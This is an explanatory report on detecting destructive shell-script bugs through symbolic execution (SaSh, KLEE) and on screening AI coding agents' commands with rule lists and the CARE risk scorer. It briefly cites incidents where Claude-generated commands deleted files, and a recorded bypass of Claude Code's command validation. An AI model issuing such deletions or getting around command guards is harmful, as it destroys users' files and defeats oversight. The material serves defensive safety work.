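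The proposed types are regular languages, which are sets of strings that a regular expression can describe. Many shell users already know this notation from `grep`. The type for each line that `lsb_release -a` prints is:

`(Distributor ID|Description|Release|Codename):\t.*`

The part in parentheses allows any one of four labels, `\t` is a tab, and `.*` is any text. The type for `grep '^desc'` is `.* → desc.*`, so it accepts any line and outputs only lines that start with `desc`. Only strings that belong to both `desc.*` and the type of the input can pass through. There are none, because all four labels start with a capital letter. A program can always decide whether two regular languages have a string in common, so the analyser can find this fault without running either command.

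Some commands need a more flexible type. For instance, `sed 's/^/0x/'` puts `0x` at the start of each line. The type `.* → 0x.*` is correct but loses whatever the analyser had inferred about the rest of the line. Lazarek and colleagues therefore allow a type with a variable, `α → 0xα`, where `α` stands for the type of the input. If the input consists of digits, the analyser can then infer that the output is `0x` followed by digits.

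The proposal contains no tests of how often these types would find real bugs. They also can't reveal every fault in the example. With `^Desc` in place of `^desc`, the pipeline can output any text, including `Debian`, so type checking finds no problem. On Debian 12, however, the description is `Debian GNU/Linux 12 (bookworm)`. It is not exactly `Debian` and doesn't end in `Linux`, so `SUFFIX` is still empty and the script deletes the whole directory.

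## Searching long scripts for destructive execution paths, and what has been found

An accurate specification of `rm` doesn't help if the analyser never reaches the line that calls it. Each independent `if` can double the number of execution paths, so twenty of them can produce about a million. This growth is called path explosion.

The Steam updater has 83 branching points before its dangerous line. If each were an independent two-way choice, the script would have 2<sup>83</sup> execution paths, or roughly 10<sup>25</sup>. An engine that explored a million of them per second would need about 300 billion years. The real number is smaller because some combinations contradict each other, but still far too large to explore in full.

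A bug finder can be useful without exploring every execution path, but its results depend on which paths it tries before its time runs out. According to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), symbolic execution tools have run around the clock in Microsoft's testing since 2008. They found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (feeding programs altered files) turned up during the development of Windows 7, and other methods had missed those bugs.

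### Following the more destructive branch first

Before its ordinary exploration, SaSh makes a quick first pass that Lazarek and colleagues call risk-directed exploration. At each conditional branch, this pass follows only the side with the higher risk score. The score is the number of commands written on that side that can destroy something according to their specifications.

In this invented script, the author meant to delete a settings folder inside the home directory but left out the folder's name:

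```
if [ -e old.log ]; then rm old.log; else echo "No old log"; fi
if [ -e new.log ]; then cat new.log; else touch new.log; fi
if [ "$1" = "--reset" ]; then
  rm -rf /tmp/job
  rm -rf "$HOME"
else
  echo "Settings kept"
fi
```

| Branch | Score if the test passes | Score if it fails | Side the first pass follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `old.log` exists | 1 | 0 | test passes |
| `new.log` exists | 0 | 0 | a tie |
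| `$1` is `--reset` | 2 | 0 | test passes |

Full exploration would cover up to eight execution paths. The first pass reaches `rm -rf "$HOME"` by following only one, and the tie doesn't matter because either side leads to that deletion. With 83 branches, the first pass would make at most 83 choices instead of exploring 2<sup>83</sup> combinations.

Ties can matter, though. In the Steam updater, `cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD` runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds. Neither outcome contains a destructive command, so both score zero, but only the failure leads to the disaster. Lazarek and colleagues list the first pass among the features SaSh used to find this bug, but they do not explain how SaSh breaks ties. It may favour the failure here, or it may keep both outcomes of an `&&`.

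The score can also send the first pass down the wrong side:

```
work=""
if [ "$1" = "--fresh" ]; then
  rm -f /tmp/job.old
  work=/tmp/job
fi
rm -rf "$work"/*
```

The branch taken with `--fresh` contains an `rm` and scores one, while the other branch is empty and scores zero. The first pass therefore follows the `--fresh` branch, which sets `work` to `/tmp/job`, and the last line looks harmless. Without `--fresh`, `work` stays empty and the last line deletes everything under the root directory. The first pass misses this because the score counts deletions inside a branch, and the danger here comes from skipping the assignment to `work`.

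SaSh would still find this bug, because its ordinary exploration follows both sides of the branch and the script has only two execution paths. If the same lines came after eighty other branches, SaSh might run out of time before finding it.

The score counts only commands that appear by name, so a call to a function `cleanup` adds nothing, even if the function contains ten `rm` commands. A destructive program that SaSh has no specification for also adds nothing, and `rm scratch.txt` counts as much as `rm -rf "$HOME"`. An attacker who knew the rule could put a few harmless deletions on one side of a branch to draw the first pass away from the other side.

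### Saving time in the rest of the search

After the first pass, SaSh explores the script in the ordinary way, and merging keeps the number of states down. Lazarek and colleagues give this example:

```
if cmd; then echo "1" > a; else echo "2" > a; fi
```

The two sides write different text into the file `a`, but SaSh doesn't model file contents, so it treats the resulting states as equivalent and keeps one. This merging leaves SaSh with at most two states at a time over ten such lines in a row, which would otherwise produce 1,024. Merging helps less when the two sides give a variable different values, as they usually do in code that reads a script's options.

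SaSh also avoids unnecessary calls to the solver. Each call has a fixed overhead because SaSh must first load its description of the state. In `rm -rf /tmp/job`, for example, the target is fixed text that names no protected location, so SaSh drops that check without calling the solver. If the path condition already requires a variable to be empty, SaSh can also compare it with any fixed text without the solver.

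Finally, SaSh divides its time budget. The first pass may use at most a third. Ordinary exploration can take over whatever the first pass leaves unused, up to half of the total, and the solver gets the remainder. SaSh reserves time for the solver because it issues warnings only after checking the assertions it has collected. If exploration used the whole budget, there would be few warnings or none. SaSh can also save its state when time runs out and continue in a later run.

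### The test on documented bugs

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh and ShellCheck on the same 61 programs, which have 116 documented bugs. They counted a bug as found by SaSh only if a warning described the actual misbehaviour. This standard was stricter than the one for ShellCheck, which gave a related warning for 42 of the bugs.

SaSh found 97 bugs (84%) within one second and 115 (99%) within 60 seconds. The one bug it missed depends on what the script's developers intended. When run on corrected versions of the programs, SaSh no longer warned about any of the fixed bugs.

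SaSh fully analysed 50 of the 61 programs within the 60-second limit, taking less than a second on average. It ran out of time on the other 11, but by then it had found the documented bugs in ten of them. One of those ten was the Steam updater, where SaSh reported the deletion after 4.8 seconds. A timeout therefore doesn't invalidate warnings SaSh has already given, but a lack of warnings is less reassuring when the analysis didn't finish.

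The researchers also repeated the test with parts of SaSh switched off:

| Version | Bugs found within 1 second | Most bugs found | Time to reach that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SaSh | 97 | 115 | 60 seconds |
| Without the first pass | 98 | 111 | 40 seconds |
| Without the first pass, the other optimisations or the optimistic assumptions | 82 | 97 | 60 seconds |

The first pass found four more bugs by the end, but it took time, which may be why the full version was one bug behind after the first second. The version without that pass found 14 more bugs than the most basic version. The reason for this gain is harder to identify, because the basic version lacked merging, the solver shortcuts and the assumption that untested commands succeed. Lazarek and colleagues credit the optimisations with an 18% improvement, but some or even most of it could come from that assumption, which also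 makes SaSh miss the plain `cd "$WORK"` followed by `rm -rf *`.

The first pass found only four of the 116 bugs, but most of the 61 programs are so short that there is little to search. The benefit is much clearer in a long program.

### The first debootstrap bug

`debootstrap` installs a basic Debian system into a directory that the user names. If the user left out the directory, the script's second argument (`$2`), an early version used the current directory instead and later deleted it. The person who reported the bug had started the script from their home directory.

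The script is 518 lines long, and the deletion is on line 510. The line that sets the deletion target to the current directory comes 276 lines earlier. In between, a `while` loop reads the script's options one at a time, using a `case` command with 20 branches.

An engine that follows every branch of this loop has 20 possibilities after one round, 400 after two, and 8,000 after three rounds, which is SaSh's default limit. It accumulates all of these before it reaches the `rm` command. Merging would remove few of the states, since the branches presumably set different variables. SaSh also doesn't record which pattern a `case` command matched, so it can't rule out contradictory combinations.

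SaSh found the bug within 30 seconds using targeted exploration, but did not find it within an hour without it. The first pass takes only one branch in each round of the loop. It can skip the other options because the bug depends on the missing directory name and hardly at all on them.

### Correct scripts and new bugs

Lazarek and colleagues timed complete analyses of 119 correct scripts from Koala, a collection of shell programs for testing research tools. Five of SaSh's nine authors also worked on Koala (Lamprou, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

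| Time limit | Koala scripts fully analysed |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 77 (65%) |
| 1 minute | 110 (92%) |
| 15 minutes | 116 (97%) |

The analysis of the last three scripts did not finish within an hour because their many loops, conditions and file changes together overload the solver. An agent could therefore check most scripts before running them without a long wait, but a few would need a time limit and some other safeguard.

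The researchers also looked for unknown bugs in open-source projects in the weeks before submitting the paper. They found 70 bugs in 44 projects, checked each one by hand, and reported them to the maintainers with proposed fixes. By the time of writing, the maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes. The other 43 may still have been pending, since the reports were only weeks old.

Judging by their descriptions, 22 of the 70 bugs could make a script delete the wrong files. Twelve of these come from missing quotation marks in cleanup commands in the compiler for P4, a language for programming network equipment. A shorter table in the paper gives 15 bugs for P4, but the full list has 12 and adds up to 70. Another bug, in Batocera Linux, overwrites logs it should have added to. Most of the rest stop something from working. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, an unset variable aborts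 a setup script, and in vLLM, a program for running language models, the code that should handle failures never runs.

Checking a bug by hand is weaker evidence than reproducing it. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2026) combined a symbolic execution tool for Python with an AI coding agent that built a test for every bug they reported. Each of the 1,050 bugs occurred when they ran its test on the unmodified application. For SaSh, the 27 accepted fixes come closest to outside confirmation.

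Atlas Group (2026), the Brown University research group that develops SaSh, announced in July that the work would appear in Prague at SOSP, an operating systems conference. In what appears to be a later revision of the paper, Lazarek and colleagues report the same results, including the 27 accepted fixes. In both versions, they promise to release the code and test data under the MIT licence, which would let others repeat the tests. The published figures so far come from SaSh's own developers.

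### Does a 99% detection rate carry over to other scripts?

SaSh's detection rate is likely to be lower than 115 out of 116 on new scripts, though nobody has measured by how much. The researchers drew its eight classes of misbehaviour from the test programs themselves, so this result measures how well SaSh detects the kinds of bugs it was designed for. Some bugs in new scripts will belong to none of these classes.

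SaSh found all 42 rewritten bugs, but this doesn't settle the question, because they are the same faults written differently. The field results are better evidence because they show that the eight classes also occur in other projects. But nobody knows how many bugs SaSh missed in those 44 projects, so we can't calculate a detection rate from these results.

Two short scripts also account for more than a quarter of the 116 bugs. The MongoDB script with the wrong comment marks has 18, and a 14-line startup file that unset `PATH`, the list of directories in which the shell looks for programs, has 12. Counting by program instead of by bug hardly changes the result, since SaSh found every documented bug in 60 of the 61 programs, but the percentage is then based on about half as many independent cases.

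Few of these cases test the search itself. Half of the programs have 11 lines or fewer. In 35 of the 61 cases, the bug has a listed depth of zero, which apparently means that SaSh can reach it without passing any branches. Only nine programs have more than 100 lines. They contain 14 of the bugs, and SaSh found 13. That is a good result, and the 13 include several of the worst disasters, but the sample is small for drawing conclusions about long scripts.

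The claim of "no false positives" needs the most care because Lazarek and colleagues define a false positive as a warning about a known bug that persists after the bug is fixed. SaSh gave no such warnings and ShellCheck gave seven, so SaSh is better at recognising a repair. The test does not count unrelated warnings. In the paper's sample run on the Steam updater, SaSh reports the deletion and then lists "more warnings", which may be real faults or false alarms.

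The Koala scripts were well suited to counting false alarms, since the researchers describe all 119 as correct and SaSh fully analysed 116 of them, but they report only the running times. Mazurak and Zdancewic did count false alarms for ABASH in 2007, using Ubuntu's start-up scripts. The field study also lacks a false-alarm count, because the researchers don't report how many warnings they had to read to find 70 real bugs.

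SaSh's false-positive rate on ordinary scripts is therefore unknown. It is unlikely to be zero, because SaSh's published rules should make it warn about some correct scripts, such as the one that used `case` to check that an unquoted argument contained only digits. For a command guard that checks every script an agent writes, the false-positive rate matters at least as much as the detection rate.

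The benchmark also provides little evidence about generated scripts. Six of its 61 programs come from incidents with Claude, and these are one to four lines long and contain eight bugs in total. SaSh found all eight and took at most 0.12 seconds per program, which is encouraging for checking single agent commands. But a tool that caught 70% of such bugs would still find all eight about 6% of the time, if the bugs were independent. People also reported these incidents because something had visibly gone wrong, so the sample leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The paper does not identify any of the longer programs as model-generated, so the 99% figure provides no direct evidence about long generated scripts.

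## Generating tests from symbolic execution

SaSh's warning about the Steam updater gives a line number and a cause, but not how to start the script so that the deletion happens. Symbolic execution can often supply this as well. When a solver finds that a path condition can hold, it can also return values that satisfy it, and a run with those values should follow the same execution path. A tester can use the values as a test input to confirm that the fault is real, then repeat the test after the repair.

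In Bailey and Nicholas's example, the input to the function is a single number, *x* = 6. A shell script also depends on its environment variables, the current directory and the files on the disk, so a test for a script has to include a small tree of files as well as the arguments.

### A cleanup script and its tests

This invented script is meant to free some space in a folder that the user names:

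```
if [ -d "$1/cache" ]; then
  rm -rf "$1/cache"
else
  rm -rf "$1"/*
fi
```

The `-d` test succeeds if the directory exists. If the folder contains a cache, the script deletes only the cache. Otherwise, it deletes everything in the folder. Write *a* for the unknown text of `$1`. The script has two execution paths, and a solver could return these values for them:

| Path condition | Argument | Files at the start | What the script deletes |
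|---|---|---|---|
| *a*`/cache` is a directory | `/tmp/t1` | `/tmp/t1/cache/x.bin`, `/tmp/t1/notes.txt` | the cache, but not the notes |
| *a*`/cache` is not a directory | `/tmp/t2` | `/tmp/t2/old.log` | `old.log` |

Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that a set of tests exercises. These two tests reach 100%, and the script works as intended in both. But if a user runs the script without an argument on a machine that has no `/cache` directory, the second `rm` command becomes `rm -rf /*`.

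The tests miss this because the harmful input follows an execution path that they already cover. The solver may return any of the many values of *a* that satisfy the second path condition, so it would return the empty string only by luck.

To force the dangerous test, the analyser adds a question at the `rm` line: can the location whose contents the script deletes be the root directory? That location is *a* followed by a slash, so the full constraint is:

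(*a*`/cache` is not a directory) ∧ (*a* + "/" = "/")

Only the empty string satisfies the second part, and the first part then requires that `/cache` not be a directory. The solver therefore returns a third test with an empty argument and no `/cache` directory. On the other execution path, the script deletes *a*`/cache`, which can never equal `/`, so the same question produces no test there.

This constraint compares text, so it misses the arguments `/` and `/tmp/..`, which also lead to the root. The tester should run the script both with no argument and with an empty one (`""`). The two have the same effect here, but under `set -u` the shell stops at a missing argument and accepts an empty one.

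SaSh would not warn about this script under its published rules, because `$1` could be `/tmp/t2`. The added question is broader than SaSh's rule. Asking it about `rm -rf "$1"` would produce a test with the argument `/`, which shows only that the command deletes what the caller names. A test generator could discard tests in which the caller explicitly names the protected location. It would still keep the third test for the cleanup script, in which the script deletes everything although the caller names no location.

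### KLEE and the standard Unix commands

*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) presented a tool that generates tests for compiled programs by symbolic execution. At every operation that could go wrong, KLEE automatically checks whether any value allowed by the path condition would cause an error. At a division, for example, it checks whether the divisor can be zero. If so, KLEE writes a test that triggers the error, then explores the rest of the program assuming the divisor is not zero.

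In one demonstration, KLEE tested `tr`, a 169-line command that replaces or deletes characters. KLEE treated the command's arguments and the contents of its input files as unknown, apart from limits on their number and size. Within two minutes it had generated 37 tests that together ran every executable statement. It also found that the command `tr [ "" ""` makes the program read past the end of an argument.

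The main experiment covered all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, which include standard commands such as `ls`, `sort` and `chmod`. On average, KLEE's tests ran more than 90% of the lines in each program. In total coverage, they beat the developers' own test suite, built over 15 years, by 16.8%. KLEE found ten fatal errors in these programs, three of which had gone unnoticed for 15 years. Across all 452 programs that Cadar and colleagues checked, it found 56 serious bugs. The faults were easy to confirm because the tests run on the unmodified programs. The Coreutils developers fixed the bugs in their programs within two days and added versions of KLEE's tests to their own suite.

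These results don't carry over directly to shell scripts. KLEE works on bytecode, an intermediate form that a compiler produces from languages such as C, and shell scripts aren't compiled to it. KLEE can test the program `rm`, but the fault in the cleanup script is in the arguments it passes to `rm`. One could try running KLEE on a compiled shell with the script as input, but KLEE would then also have to explore the shell's parsing and expansion code, and commands like `rm` would still be separate programs outside the analysis.

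### Mixing real and symbolic runs

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on an ordinary input and records the condition at each branch that depends on that input. It then picks one of these branches, keeps the conditions recorded before it, negates the chosen branch's condition, and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies them all. The next run uses that input and goes the other way at that branch.

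For the cleanup script, the tool might start with the argument `/tmp/t2`, a folder that has no cache. It would record the condition that `/tmp/t2/cache` is not a directory. Reversing this condition gives a second test, in which the tool creates the cache folder before the script starts.

Bailey and Nicholas explain that the real run reduces the solver's work, because its execution path is known to be possible. It also supplies real results for calls that are hard to model. That would be useful for shell scripts, which depend heavily on the output of other programs. SaSh usually treats such output as unknown, while a concolic tool would use the text the command actually printed. However, the tool has to run the script to get that output, which might differ on the user's machine.

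### Running the tests without doing damage

The third test for the cleanup script destroys the tester's own files if it runs in the wrong place. Guillemot lost his home directory that way.

A temporary folder is enough for the tests that use `/tmp/t1` and `/tmp/t2`, but not for the third test, because an empty argument leads to the root of the disk wherever the tester puts the folder. One solution is to replace `rm` with a recorder, a harmless program of the same name that only writes down its arguments:

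```
#!/bin/sh
for arg in "$@"; do printf '[%s]\n' "$arg"; done >> "$LOG"
```

The tester saves this as an executable file called `rm` and puts its directory first in `PATH`, so the shell finds it before the real command. After the third test, the log contains `[-rf]`, `[/bin]`, `[/etc]` and so on. The brackets also show unwanted word splitting, since an unquoted `/tmp/old job` would appear as `[/tmp/old]` and `[job]`.

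A recorder alone is not safe enough for an unfamiliar script. It does nothing if the script calls `/bin/rm` by its full path, sets its own `PATH`, deletes with `find -delete`, or empties a file with `>`. The tests should therefore run inside a container or virtual machine with a disposable root directory and no network access.

Recorders can also change the result of a test. If a script deletes a folder and later checks whether it exists, a recorder leaves the folder in place, so the script takes the wrong branch. With a disposable root, the tester can let the real `rm` run and compare the files before and after. In the third test, the real command would also delete the programs that later lines need, but by then the fault is already clear. The design for *NaSh* includes disposable environments like this, along with a summary of every file that a run adds, deletes or changes.

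### The files a script expects to find

A solver only has to satisfy the path condition, so for the second branch of the cleanup script it could return `/tmp/t2` as an empty folder. The wildcard would then match nothing, `rm` would receive the literal text `/tmp/t2/*`, and the `-f` option would suppress the error. The test would count towards coverage without showing what the command does when the folder contains files.

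A useful test needs the kind of file tree that the script's author had in mind. Rodriguez and Wang (2021) addressed this problem by inferring the directory tree that a file-handling script assumes. The script's own commands give much of it away, as in this invented example:

```
cd "$1/data"
tar -cf ../backup/data.tar .
rm -rf old/*
```

The script packs the contents of `data` into an archive and then deletes the old files. For `cd` to succeed, `$1` must contain a directory called `data`. For `tar` to succeed, there must be a `backup` directory beside it. The last line makes sense only if `data` contains a directory `old` with something in it. Together these requirements give the starting state for an ordinary test:

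```
$1/
  data/
    old/
      2025.csv
  backup/
```

The same tree also yields tests for failure, if the tester removes one item at a time:

| Missing item | What happens |
|---|---|
| `backup` | `tar` cannot write the archive, and `rm` deletes the only copy of `2025.csv`. |
| `data` | `cd` fails, and `rm` empties any folder called `old` in the caller's current directory. |
| `old` | The script deletes nothing. |

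SaSh would overlook the first two faults because the script does not test whether `tar` and `cd` succeed. To expose the missing `data` directory, the test must also start in a directory that has its own `old` folder with a file inside, because otherwise the run loses no files and looks harmless.

Inferring the tree also prevents impossible tests. A solver using SaSh's flat table could return a state that no file system can hold, such as one in which `/tmp/t1/cache` is a directory and `/tmp/t1` is an ordinary file.

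### Deciding whether a result is wrong

If a test ends with three files deleted, someone has to decide whether the script should have deleted them. Testers call the rule for deciding this an oracle. For most generated scripts, nobody has written down the intended behaviour.

The simplest oracles check for damage that almost nobody wants. They could use SaSh's classes of misbehaviour, so that a test fails if the script deletes a protected location or overwrites a file that nothing has read. General rules like these can find real faults. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) describes a tool that tests shells by generating scripts for them to run. A valid script should finish without an error, and an invalid one should produce an error message or a suitable exit status. With these rules, the tool found eight bugs in the mksh shell, seven of which the maintainers confirmed.

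A tester can compare two programs that should behave alike without specifying the right answer. Cadar and colleagues used KLEE to compare 67 commands from Busybox, a collection for small devices, with their Coreutils equivalents, and found functional errors and many inconsistencies. A tester could also have a model write two scripts for the same request, run both on the same file tree, and compare the resulting files. *NaSh* gives the example of a request to delete all log files in `/logs`, which doesn't specify whether to include subdirectories or hidden files such as `.system.log`. If one script deletes the hidden file and the other keeps it, the tester can ask the user which result they want. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both scripts share.

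A language model can also write the intended behaviour as a contract, a set of statements about what must hold before and after the program runs. For the cleanup script, it might state that nothing outside the named folder changes. Granberry and colleagues had an agent infer contracts for Python functions from their names, comments, callers and existing checks. They point out that a contract that requires too little of the result is harder to notice than one that requires too much, because it misses the bug silently instead of producing a false alarm that someone can examine. For a generated script, the user's request is better evidence of intent than the code, but a model that misread the request when writing the script may misread it again when writing the contract.

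The one bug SaSh missed in its benchmark shows why a checker needs to know what a script is meant to do. The Debian installer `debootstrap` had an option, `--print-debs`, that printed a list of packages. If the user also named a target directory, the script deleted that directory after printing the list. SaSh allows such deletions by default. According to Lazarek and colleagues, it could treat every argument as a protected location, but that would produce many false warnings. A contract stating that `--print-debs` deletes nothing would catch the bug without flagging other scripts.

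### Combining language models with solvers

Recent systems use a language model to guess a program's purpose and environment, and a solver to analyze its branch conditions exactly. Published evaluations of these systems mostly use ordinary Python and Java projects, so they provide only indirect evidence about generated code.

Granberry and colleagues worked on Python web applications, which depend on a database much as a shell script depends on a file tree. Their agent reads the application's code to determine which values the database can hold, then writes a stand-in for the database that returns unknown values within those limits. A fixed value would limit the analysis to one execution path, while an unrestricted one would allow rows that the real database could never contain. The symbolic execution tool, CrossHair, searches for inputs that violate the contracts. Separate agents judge each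 violation before the confirming tests run.

Without preparation, CrossHair could execute only 4.5% of the 5,406 functions that had contracts. Starting the web framework raised this to 29.5%, and adding the agent's model of the database raised it to 81%. CrossHair explored only 3.6% of the functions exhaustively. It reported violations in 39.1%, but most were false alarms caused by inaccuracies in the database model. An analyser that invents file trees for a shell script would probably also need its reported violations confirmed.

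CrossHair accounted for 221 of the 1,050 confirmed bugs, and the agent noticed the other 829 while writing contracts. The same language model, when asked only to inspect the code, found 1,824 reproducible bugs but missed about a third of CrossHair's. CrossHair's bugs were mostly crashes on unusual inputs, such as empty strings, missing fields and strange characters. Empty strings and stray spaces also cause some of the worst shell deletions, so a solver may be worth adding to a model's review of a script even if the model finds more bugs overall.

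Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROTESTGEN*, divide the work according to the type of execution path. Their system gives purely numerical path conditions in Java programs to the solver Z3. When a path condition depends on objects, library calls or complicated text, a language model proposes an input and another model checks it by tracing the code. A model then turns the inputs into complete tests, and the system measures which branches they reach. On 2,971 methods from 14 projects, it gave these results, compared with Panta, an earlier system that relies on the model to work out the inputs:

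| Model | Line coverage, Panta | Line coverage, NEUROTESTGEN | Branch coverage, Panta | Branch coverage, NEUROTESTGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.9% | 75.9% | 65.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 92.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

The gain is much smaller with the stronger model, which can find most of the inputs without a solver. Only 19% of the execution paths were purely numerical. That share would be close to zero in a shell script, where nearly every condition concerns text or files, so this design would leave almost everything to the language model.

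High coverage would not reveal the fault in the cleanup script either, since two harmless tests already cover both branches. Zhang and colleagues also keep only passing tests and send failing ones back to the model for correction. That makes sense when building a test suite around working code, but a search for dangerous deletions needs to keep the failing tests.

*RECON* (Bappah, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) traces backwards from a sensitive operation in an Android app to find the conditions under which the app reaches it. A language model explains each condition. RECON ran 5.8 times faster than a conventional symbolic execution tool, partly because it skips code that doesn't lead to the target. A shell analyser could trace backwards from each `rm` in the same way. However, RECON produces conditions for a person to read, not formulas for a solver, so a further step would have to turn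 them into tests.

### Test generators for shell scripts

No published tool appears to generate tests for ordinary shell scripts from their path conditions. ShellFuzzer generates scripts to find bugs in the shells that run them, and SaSh, as published, reports warnings rather than tests.

*NaSh* proposes a tool for generating tests for model-written shell scripts. A language model would first split the user's request into an overall workflow and a set of small tasks, then write code for each. An engine would translate the workflow's branches and loops into constraints, and a solver would produce environments that exercise those branches and loops. The tool would use descriptions of common commands to choose suitable options and input files, and would use random inputs for commands that have no description. The paper contains no implementation results.

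One script in that paper deletes every file in the current directory that is not open in the text editor Vim. Vim marks an open file by creating a hidden one beside it, such as `.draft.txt.swp` for `draft.txt`. The script skips subdirectories and files whose names end in `.swp`. A test generator could exercise every branch in a single run on a directory that contains a subdirectory, a visible `.swp` file, a file open in Vim and a file that nobody is editing. Only the last should be deleted, and a user who can't read shell code could check that result.

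SaSh already has part of what a test generator needs, because when it warns, any values that satisfy the path condition lead to the fault, at least within SaSh's model. For the Steam updater, though, those values are a failed `cd` and an empty `STEAMROOT`, neither of which a user supplies directly. To produce the command `sh update.sh`, SaSh would have to work out `${0%/*}` from `$0` instead of taking the shortcut that Narsipur defends. His defence is much weaker when the aim is a runnable test.

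## Screening an agent's commands before they run

Generating tests for a script and running them in a disposable environment can take minutes. An agent may issue hundreds of shell commands in a session, most of them single lines used once, so it needs a much faster check. A command guard intercepts each command just before it reaches the shell and allows or blocks it, ideally within a few milliseconds.

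The guard receives the text of one command and perhaps the current directory, but often not the user's request or the commands that will follow. If an agent writes a script to `cleanup.sh` and then issues `sh cleanup.sh`, the command doesn't show what the script deletes. The guard would have to open the file and analyse it like any other generated script. Published tests of command guards mostly use single commands, so they provide little evidence about whole scripts.

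### Lists of allowed and blocked commands

Claude Code uses three kinds of rules. A deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule makes the agent wait for the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the command run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text.

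Suppose that a user allows `Bash(git *)`, sets an ask rule for `Bash(git clean *)` and denies `Bash(rm *)`. In the mode where the user approves actions by hand, this happens:

| Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `git add notes.txt` | runs | It matches the allow rule. |
| `git clean -fd` | waits for approval | The ask rule takes priority over the allow rule. |
| `git status; rm -rf old` | blocked | Claude Code splits the line at the semicolon, and the second part matches the deny rule. |
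| `npm test` | waits for approval | No rule matches. |

Without the ask rule, the broad `Bash(git *)` would also let `git clean -fd` run, and that command deletes files that git isn't tracking.

Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, which it normally runs without asking. The search command `find` is on the list, but Claude Code asks first if the command includes an action such as `-delete`. It also asks if `find` has an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could expand the wildcard into an option like `-delete`. Claude Code also asks for the user's approval when a command is too complicated for it to parse completely.

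OpenAI's *Rules* describes a simpler scheme for Codex. OpenAI still labels the scheme experimental. Each rule lists the words a command must start with to match and gives one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbid. If several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. The rules control which commands may run outside Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach.

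Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line is a plain chain such as `git add . && rm -rf /`. It then checks the `rm` command separately, so permission for `git add` doesn't cover it. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a branch, Codex applies the rules to the whole line as a single command. Most dangerous deletions in real scripts, such as `rm -rf "$WORK"/*`, contain at least one of these. Neither agent's rules determine the value of `WORK`, so they can't distinguish a normal cleanup from one that empties the disk.

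Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the command filters of six coding agents:

| Agent | Default rules | How users write their own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | wildcards |
| Codex CLI | 120 | opening words |
| OpenCode | 10 | wildcards |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | regular expressions |
| Cursor | none | wildcards, only to allow commands |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | regular expressions |

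A longer list doesn't necessarily give better protection, since one rule may cover thousands of commands and another only one.

Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends sandboxing for limits that don't depend on the command's text. Attackers may also find flaws in the code that checks commands. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) records one such flaw as CVE-2025-66032, and *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists 1.0.93 as the version that fixed it.

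Users can add a hook, a program of their own that Claude Code runs before each action. The hook receives the full text of the command and could pass it to ShellCheck or a symbolic execution engine. A hook can block a command, but according to Anthropic, its approval doesn't override deny or ask rules, and it can't approve certain `rm` and `rmdir` commands at all.

### How CARE scores a command

With a list of rules, the verdict on each command comes from whichever rule matches it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that instead combines several kinds of evidence and calls a language model only when that evidence is inconclusive.

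CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form, without running any part of it. For instance, it removes an outer `sh -c` and treats the text inside as the command. It then parses the result and computes four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What CARE examines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | how the command's parts fit together | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 0.30 for an embedded command, 1.00 for piping text into a shell that runs it |
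| Meaning | the program and its main options | 0 for `ls`, 0.15 for `cp`, 0.40 for `rsync`, 0.75 for `sudo`, 1.00 for `rm -rf /` |
| Location | the files involved, and whether the command reads or writes them | 0 for the project folder, 0.10 for reading a file in `/etc`, 0.70 for writing one, 0.85 for any use of a private SSH key in the home directory |
| Patterns | matches with 139 known dangerous patterns | the rule's confidence multiplied by a weight for its source |

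The weight in the last row is 1.00 for rules based on MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, 0.85 for rules based on GTFOBins (a public list of Unix programs that attackers misuse), and 0.60 for rules the researchers wrote themselves. If a command involves several file paths or matches several patterns, CARE uses the highest value. CARE also raises the meaning score, up to 1, when a command's options or context make it riskier.

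The guard then adds the scores with fixed weights:

total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × location + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

A command runs if its total is below 0.15 and doesn't run if its total is 0.35 or more. Totals in between are borderline. Liu and colleagues call the total a heuristic, so 0.30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of damage.

One of their examples is a harmless command that copies a finished build to another machine:

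```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

The meaning score is 0.40 because `rsync` can send files over a network. The location score is 0. A rule for transfers between machines gives a pattern score of 0.75, and the structure score is 0 because the command has no pipes or embedded commands. The total is:

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345

That score is only 0.005 below the threshold at which CARE blocks a command outright. By comparison, `rm -rf /var/log/*`, which deletes a machine's system logs, scores 0.95 for meaning and 1 for both location and patterns, so its total is at least 0.885 whatever it scores for structure.

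The largest weight is 0.3, so no single score can reach 0.35 alone, and an outright block needs at least two kinds of evidence. For borderline commands, one strong danger sign is enough for CARE to block the command without consulting the language model. The signs are a match with a high-confidence rule from a public catalogue, a high meaning score in a dangerous category, a write to a protected system location, and access to a secret file.

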